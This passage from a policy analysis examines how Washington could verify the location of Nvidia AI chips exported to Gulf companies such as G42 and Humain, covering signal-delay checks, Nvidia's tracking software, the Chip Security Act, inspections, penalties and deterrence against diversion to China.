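Someone trying to cheat can delay the chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Suppose the chip is 3,000 kilometers from the landmark. The signal needs at least 30 milliseconds for the round trip. If someone holds the reply back for another 10, the landmark will calculate a maximum distance of 4,000 kilometers. For the chip to appear to be within 400 kilometers, its reply would have to arrive within 4 milliseconds, before the landmark's signal could have reached the chip.

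A slow answer therefore proves very little, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest answer. If every answer is slow, BIS has a reason to send someone to look.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections could also mislead a location check. This affects systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds. The verifier can avoid the problem by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, as the maximum signal speed. The 4-millisecond circle would then have a radius of 600 kilometers.

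Either circle is small enough to rule out China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi at its nearest point. But a circle of 400 kilometers around a landmark in Abu Dhabi also includes Dubai, Doha and part of southern Iran. BIS could not use the test to find out whether G42 had moved a rack to an unlisted company across town, a move that would need a license. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside all of their circles. But they still could not identify the building, because proving that a chip is within 10 kilometers requires a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, and ordinary network equipment and the signing itself would usually take longer than that.

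The calculation also rests on assumptions about the equipment:

- The secret key has to stay inside the chip. If someone extracts it, another device can answer in the chip's place, as Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain.
- The landmark has to be where the verifier thinks it is, and nobody else can control it. A landmark inside a G42 building would need protection from G42.
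- BIS needs a list that connects each key to a serial number and an authorized place. Otherwise it won't notice a chip that never answers.
- The chip has to be installed, switched on and connected. The method can't follow a chip on a plane or in a warehouse.

The last limitation matters for the Gulf because chips may wait in storage until a building is ready. BIS would need documents or visits to cover that period.

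A rudimentary version of the method already works on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version for Blackwell chips. The highest estimate for the cost of the landmark network is $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the roughly $3 billion that 35,000 GB300s cost.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers its customers' governments some reassurance through Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server that sends data about the chips to an online service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says the customer can then view its chips worldwide or grouped by the physical or cloud location where they were enrolled.

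The software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and can also confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It only monitors the chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip found in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

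It was optional for customers until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their records will support BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a day before Huang faced questions in Congress about smuggling.

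Core42 and Humain seem to fit the description because both rent out AI chips and have their headquarters abroad, though Nvidia's announcement as reported did not name them. Microsoft and the other American companies in the Gulf do not fit it. The requirement could therefore add a check on G42's license-free chips that no US regulation now imposes. G42 has also announced its own location monitoring.

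It is too early to know how well the check will work. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits, TecnoAndroid notes. The company also has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software could provide strong evidence that a chip is not in China if Nvidia measures signal delays from its own landmarks, but it adds little to an inventory list if it only shows the location the customer entered when enrolling the server. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

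### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about signs of diversion, such as disabled tracking. The original text gave the department 180 days and called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

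The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that they had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

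On December 3, 2026, lawmakers agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As of December 5, the bill was not yet law. Eastland describes the version under discussion as requiring a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because a measurement from a landmark server is independent of the chip's owner, while an inventory system may only repeat what the owner reports.

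The act would apply to exports whether or not they need a license, so it would cover new chips for G42. But it may come too late for many of them. If the president signs it at the end of December and the 180-day period is still in the text, the Commerce Department's deadline will be about the end of June 2027. G42's license-free status expires on April 6. Any chips it receives before then could arrive without the new safeguards, although Nvidia could add some of these safeguards later through a software update.

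### Who would inspect in the Gulf

The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register mentions BIS's export control officers in the UAE but does not give the number of officers or data-center visits. BIS has published no such figures for the Gulf deals, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has checked a serial number at these data centers.

One officer could do the 300 checks needed to detect a 1% loss among 35,000 chips in about 25 hours, at five minutes per check. But the officer also has to watch all the other sensitive American goods that pass through the country, and the number of data centers is growing.

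BIS as a whole is short of money. It lost staff in 2025, and its budget fell by $20 million, according to American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*. The Commerce Department asked Congress to raise the budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough.

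Even with more money, BIS would need the host government's consent to inspect a site in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, because American officials have no police powers there. A license can require Humain to admit inspectors, but the Saudi government could still refuse to let them work. In the UAE, the government would be deciding whether to allow an inspection of a company chaired by its own national security adviser.

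Abu Dhabi has good reasons to agree to inspections. G42 wants BIS to renew its status, and its chief executive reportedly told the CIA in 2023 that Americans could have access to the company's data centers. But inspections are less useful if the operator gets weeks of notice. The two governments could agree to a set number of short-notice visits each year, but neither has announced such an agreement.

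Private auditors might be easier to accept because they would not be agents of a foreign state. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS share its shipping data with the accredited auditors they propose. The auditors could carry out visits and video walkthroughs, while BIS investigated the suspicious cases. Judging by the Megaspeed audit, neither the seller nor the owner of the chips should choose the auditor. BIS could assign one at random and charge the operator for the work.

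Cheaper remote checks would let inspectors concentrate on the most doubtful sites. Landmark servers could test every working chip each day. If a chip stopped responding, the operator would have to show it on a video call, and an inspector would visit if the operator couldn't. Applying most of these measures to G42 before April 2027 would require the company's cooperation or new legislation. BIS could require them of Humain and QAI in their next licenses.

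### Has anything gone missing?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that chips had been diverted from the data centers in the Gulf deals. The American Security Project mentions reports from 2022 that G42 was transferring advanced American semiconductors to China, some of which allegedly improved Chinese missiles. The missile allegation appears to be the one the Financial Times reported in 2025, and it concerns events before the deals.

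The clean record is only mildly reassuring, because the chips had not been there long. Humain had held its first chips for about a year, and G42 for about seven months. Megaspeed started importing chips in 2023, and Nvidia's audit came more than two years later.

The buyers are a better reason for confidence. In most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had an obvious use for. G42 and Humain are well known, have large data centers to fill and want to buy many more chips, so they would risk a great deal by selling a few racks to China. Deliberate diversion by either company is therefore unlikely. Theft by an employee or contractor is harder to rule out, but a random check of serial numbers could detect it.

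## What Washington can do when a condition is broken

Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, Washington can't take them back unless the host government lets it. It can fine the company, prosecute anyone its courts can reach, and block further chip sales. The available penalties depend on what kind of promise the company broke. Before July 2026, a company that violated a security condition in an export license for the UAE also violated US law, and the same is still true of Humain's license. G42's newer chips came without a license, so BIS can penalize the company over them only if it breaks the export regulations themselves.

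### The penalties

The remedies run roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Remedy | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Use in a comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None needed | Any company or government | G42, several times since 2023 |
| Civil fine | Export Control Reform Act | Anyone who breaks the EAR, including foreign companies | Seagate, $300 million in 2023 |
| Prosecution | The same act, through the Justice Department | Anyone US courts can reach | 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations |
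| Revoking a license or license-free status | The EAR, which BIS can amend without notice | Humain; G42, Core42 and the eight American companies | Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China in 2025, though not for a breach |
| Entity List | Part 744 of the EAR | Named companies anywhere | Megaspeed and six others in November 2026 |
| Ending support and updates | Suppliers' contracts, and sometimes General Prohibition 10 | Owners of diverted hardware | Dell's customer Aperia in 2025 |
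| Halting future chips | License denials, export bans and new country rules | One company or a whole country | China's ZTE in 2018 |

Warnings have worked on G42 before. In one case, a CIA officer raised problems and they soon disappeared. Jacob Helberg of the State Department gave Congress a similar account, saying the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Such warnings are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how many the Emiratis ignored.

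The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of about $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's help, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Collecting the fine is easier if the company has assets in the United States, as Core42 does. Seagate, which paid $300 million for supplying foreign-made hard drives to Huawei, is an American company.

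Criminal penalties are harsher, with up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors need the defendant in court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Even in the Super Micro case, which involves an American server maker, Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Jay Puri* reports that one of the three defendants is based in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. Another pleaded guilty, and the third denies the charges. The count of 17 defendants comes from a government statement reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

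A friendly host government may not help much either. In 2025 Singapore and the United States jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned Alice Huang, then an executive there. Singapore let her go because it did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026. Abu Dhabi may be even less willing to act, because it would be investigating a company chaired by the president's brother, while Singapore had no reported stake in Megaspeed.

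BIS can revoke a license without notice. It could also take G42 off the license-free list immediately, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rule changes from public comment and the usual delay before taking effect. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule also lets BIS tell an individual supplier that particular chips need a license because of the risk that Chinese companies will use them remotely.

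Adding a company to the Entity List requires less proof than prosecuting it. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to add. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies over a "significant risk" of diversion, without stating in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The lower standard would be useful in the Gulf, where the proof might be inaccessible inside a data center, but it also makes mistakes more likely. Alibaba insists that BIS listed its Singapore subsidiary in error, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

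Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, probably overstated the problem when he said the Megaspeed listing would have "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out a provision on foreign-made chips (Head Topics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). BIS has kept a separate rule that brings advanced chips under US jurisdiction worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster. If BIS put G42 on the Entity List, the company would need licenses again even if it stayed on the license-free list, because that list does not override part 744.

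Ending support is a slower punishment. Nvidia's policy is to deny service and updates to diverted products, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia, a Singapore company, in February 2025 because of diversion concerns. By then, a Shanghai company's loan papers already included 22 Dell servers that Aperia had bought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Mapping Alleged Chinese Spy Network Behind Banned Nvidia Chip Flows To China* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

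The chips keep working without support. At an American supercomputing center, chips failed at a rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 35,000 chips who could get no replacements would lose about 470 in three years. A GB300 rack also needs pumps, network parts and software fixes, so computing capacity would fall faster than this, but the decline would still take years.

The broadest penalties fall on countries. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip license requirements and a lower export-control status. A lower status could undo the upgrade the UAE received in July and affect its trade in satellites and many other goods. BIS has not announced any such penalty against a Gulf state.

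### Recall and remote shutdown

No published term of the Gulf deals lets Washington recall chips or disable them remotely. The conditions of Humain's license are secret and might include a duty to return chips, but neither the company nor BIS has mentioned one. The system G42 announced in February 2026 is for tracking chips and verifying users. Helberg described it as a possible voluntary model for other large companies.

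Nvidia opposes building a "kill switch" into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that attackers could find and use one, which would be especially dangerous because the chips run systems in hospitals and aircraft. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government attempt in the 1990s to build official access into encrypted communications. That attempt failed partly because researchers found security flaws.

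Reber's objection is serious in the Gulf, where Iran has already bombed data centers. A stolen shutdown command would let an attacker disable one without missiles.

Some researchers have proposed a more limited design than a universal off switch, in which chips need a new authorization code every few months and slow down or stop without it. BIS could then disable a stolen rack by withholding its code. But someone would still have to guard the key that signs the codes, and a bureaucratic delay could shut down an honest customer's chips. Gulf buyers would also be paying billions of dollars for machines that a future president could turn off, which is what "sovereign AI" is supposed to prevent.

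Nvidia has partly changed its position on tracking. In 2025 Reber rejected permanent hardware controls and defended software tools that users control. In November 2026 the company made its tracking software mandatory for some foreign data centers. It has not announced a similar change on shutdown.

### The right of return in the nuclear agreement

The 2009 agreement that gave the UAE access to American civilian nuclear technology contains a remedy missing from the published chip deals. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, cited that agreement's "strict safeguards" when he defended the chip deal in a Fox News opinion article after President Trump's visit in May 2025. Because the chip deals lack the remedy, the comparison helps his case less than he suggested.

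The US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return, which lets the United States demand back the material and equipment it supplied if the partner country sets off a nuclear explosive or ends international safeguards. The UAE also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and breaking that promise would give Washington grounds to end cooperation and ask for its property back. The text of the UAE agreement is public, and IAEA inspectors check compliance.

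Returning chips would be easier than returning reactor parts. The 486 racks needed for 35,000 GB300s weigh about 780 tonnes, or roughly six loads for a large cargo plane. But Washington would need the cooperation of a government that had just broken a condition or let a company break one. A right of return would be useful mainly because refusing to return the chips would clearly breach the agreement.

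BIS could write such a right into Humain's next license, or make it part of a deal to renew G42's status. The buyer would probably insist on compensation, as nuclear partners do. The amount would fall over time, because a three-year-old chip is worth much less than a new one.

### The threat to stop selling

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, call the threat to cut off future export licenses the government's strongest tool. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer has to keep buying replacements.

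The argument has four premises. Washington is likely to detect a breach, the buyer needs future chips more than it would gain by cheating, no other supplier can replace them, and Washington will carry out the threat. They fit together in a simple inequality. Cheating is a bad bet for the buyer if:

D × E × L > G

D is the chance that Washington detects the breach, and E is the chance that it then stops sales. L is what the buyer would lose if sales stopped, and G is what it would gain from the breach. L would be smaller if the buyer could turn to a rival supplier.

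Suppose a Gulf company buys 350 GB300s for about $86,000 each and secretly sells them to China for twice that, making a profit of about $30 million. If losing access to new chips would cost the company $1 billion, it should expect to lose money on the sale as long as the chance that Washington both detects it and cuts the company off is more than 3%. If the chance of detection is 50%, the chance that Washington then acts needs to be only more than 6%.

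This makes deliberate smuggling by G42 or Humain look foolish, even if enforcement is poor. The calculation is different for an employee who would keep the money and doesn't much care about the company's future supply. The argument also fails when the gain isn't commercial, such as computing power for a government at war.

**Detection.** A random check of serial numbers can find missing chips, but a Chinese tenant behind a convincing front company is much harder to catch, and no regulation requires G42 to admit inspectors. The chance of detecting that kind of breach may be close to zero, in which case the size of the punishment hardly matters. Washington does have other sources. American intelligence contradicted some of G42's assurances in 2023, and BIS can stop sales on suspicion, without the evidence a criminal court would require. This gives a nervous company a reason to comply, but it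 does not replace customer records.

**The need for new chips.** The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Suppose Washington cuts off a company whose chips equal 1% of one quarter's worldwide sales, measured by computing power. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow 16-fold in three years, and the company's existing chips would then equal about 0.06% of a quarter's sales.

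The old chips still run as fast as before, though. A ministry that used them to translate documents can keep doing so, and a company that had stockpiled chips might hardly notice the ban for a year or two, by which time there could be a new president.

That objection applies more to a ministry than to G42, which rents out computing power. Its customers can leave long before its chips wear out, and older chips rent for less as newer ones arrive. G42 also has a 5-gigawatt campus to fill. If chip sales to G42 stopped after the first 200 megawatts, it couldn't use much of the land and power it had planned and partly paid for.

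**Other suppliers.** Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued in 2025 that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of chips China could make. The argument is still strong for companies that want to train leading models. It is weaker for companies that mainly run finished models, because less advanced Chinese chips can do that work and China has good reason to offer low prices to a customer Washington has just penalized.

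G42 could also rent American chips in someone else's data center. The November rule restricts large rentals only when the renter is a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, so it does not cover Emirati companies. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is investing in a data center near Paris with the French AI developer Mistral. Just Security interprets this as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside the American and Chinese systems. But renting computing power in France would not supply chips for the data centers in Abu Dhabi, and moving customers from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would be slow and expensive. A cutoff would still hurt, though probably less each year as Chinese chips improve.

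### Would Washington carry out the threat?

The premise that Washington would keep a penalty in place is the one most open to doubt, as the ZTE case shows. In 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecom manufacturer that had violated an earlier settlement. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. President Trump then said he was working with China's president to get it back in business. The department lifted the ban that July, about three months after imposing it, when ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

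Megaspeed is a more recent test. US investigators opened a case in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Some Treasury officials wanted Megaspeed blacklisted, but Commerce delayed, according to CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the delay. BIS, which had added no companies to the Entity List for 13 months, listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, after the affair between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive had become a national scandal.

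A president is unlikely to cut off G42 over a minor breach, such as a few missing racks, because the US needs the UAE's military help and bases. It had no such reason to protect Megaspeed. The UAE has carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. An American official told the Journal that this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. American forces also use Emirati bases, which have become more important since the war began.

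But the UAE also depends on the United States. Iran is attacking the UAE, so restricting American forces over a chip dispute would be a large risk. The American bases probably protect G42 from severe punishment for a minor breach, but they would protect it less if American chips turned up in a Chinese weapons laboratory.

American companies would also lobby against a cutoff. Microsoft has billions of dollars at stake in the UAE and, like Silver Lake, owns shares in G42. Emirati funds have invested in leading American AI developers. EnterpriseAM argues that this gives the administration a strong incentive to keep allowing chip exports, because AI companies have been supporting the stock market. BIS could reduce the damage by punishing G42 without changing the American companies' status, but this would still hurt OpenAI, whose Abu Dhabi cluster G42 is building.

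Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, more than half of the price. MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value at one dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of a stablecoin normally invests the money behind it and keeps the interest. At 4%, that would be $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

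The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", but no public evidence shows that the investment bought a decision. G42 also waited ten months after the deal for its first approval, which makes the timing less suspicious. The war is enough to explain the July rule.

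Whether there was a bargain doesn't matter much for enforcement, though. If G42 broke the rules, the president would have to decide whether to punish a company controlled by one of his family's main business partners. Even an honest decision to be lenient would look bad, and lower-level officials might prefer not to bring him the case. Commerce Department staff already have reason to be discouraged. In 2025 they advised against easing controls on the UAE, partly because of G42's use of Huawei equipment, but senior officials including Kessler disregarded them, according to Mail.ru's Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting.

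The scandal over Nvidia has made inaction politically riskier. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Republicans were as angry as Democrats. According to Hendrix's transcript, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "That door must be slammed shut." The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Democrats take control of Congress in January. They can hold hearings and demand documents about the UAE, but to take away G42's status by law they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

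### What the April 2027 expiry adds

Officials usually have to act to punish a company, so anyone who objects can delay them. But Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms that G42's status lapses unless BIS acts. A cautious official could let it lapse without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Without a renewal, G42 would return to the license system after the deadline. This is much milder than a ban, since BIS could approve G42's next order the following day. But BIS could again set conditions on each license, and G42 might accept inspections or an independent audit of its existing chips in return for renewal. The weeks before the deadline are therefore a better time to ask for such checks than the months after a renewal.

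There are some large gaps. Chips that arrive before April stay where they are. The eight American companies and the UAE government keep their license-free status, so a ministry could continue buying chips after G42 had lost the right to do so. The ministry could not legally pass them to G42 without a license, but G42 could rent computing power from one of the American companies.

Washington may also use this leverage to get something other than security, such as Emirati investment or an American stake in G42. If it renewed G42's status in exchange for shares, it would have less to offer in return for inspections. A permanent renewal would give up the leverage, while a six-month renewal would at least require both sides to negotiate again in October.

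### Four possible breaches

#### A few chips resold

Suppose a G42 employee sells one rack of 72 chips, worth about $6 million, to a broker who ships it to China. This would clearly violate the EAR, with or without a license. BIS could fine those responsible up to about $12 million and put the broker on the Entity List. The Justice Department could charge the employee but could not try him while he stayed in the UAE. Emirati prosecutors could also act under the country's own export-control laws.

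Cutting off G42 would be excessive if the company found the theft and reported it, and it would discourage other operators from reporting thefts. BIS generally reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and that is the right approach here. If G42's managers arranged the sale or hid it, revoking the company's status would be reasonable almost regardless of the sum involved.

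#### A concealed Chinese tenant

The operator's fastest remedy is to close the account. But if a Chinese developer has rented 5,000 chips for 90 days through a front company, it may already have trained its model and copied the weights, which no penalty can recover.

Whether Washington can punish the operator depends on what the operator knew. An operator that made honest checks and was deceived may have broken no rule, because the November rule requires "knowledge" of the forbidden use. One that ignored obvious warning signs could be fined, but the amount is hard to predict. It could be about $65 million if based on twice the $32.4 million rental bill, or about $860 million if based on twice the value of the chips. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which supports the higher figure, but the operator could reply that it sold only a service. WilmerHale doubts that BIS's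 authority over such services is settled, so the case could also test whether the rule is lawful.

BIS may prefer to withhold new chips to avoid that argument. It has already threatened "future export restrictions" against operators that were over the limit before November 19 and do not get a license in time.

#### A government order to hand over capacity

If the Emirati government ordered G42 to give 10,000 chips to the defense ministry, the transfer might be legal under US export rules, because the ministry, like G42, has license-free status and the exemption in the Federal Register covers transfers within the UAE. Before July 2026 the transfer would have needed a license, and a similar transfer in Saudi Arabia still would.

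Washington could object, amend the list and stop future sales. That threat would be least effective at deterring a government from seizing computing power, because a government would probably do so only in an emergency, when it cared more about the next month than the next three years. Washington might also need the UAE's help in the same emergency.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest dividing chips among several companies in advance to make seizure harder, since nationalizing and combining the companies' data centers would not be simple. Neither dividing the chips nor an American operator's power to cancel its credentials would stop a government willing to wipe the machines and start again.

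#### A missed investment pledge

If the UAE falls behind on its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, nobody has violated the EAR, so BIS can't fine G42 and the Justice Department has no crime to charge. Without published targets, it would also be hard to show that the UAE had fallen behind.

Washington can still make the Emiratis wait for chips, as it reportedly did in 2025. Since July 2026 it can't do this to G42 by delaying an application, but it could let the company's status expire in April. It can still delay applications for Saudi Arabia, because Humain has to apply for nearly all the chips it wants.
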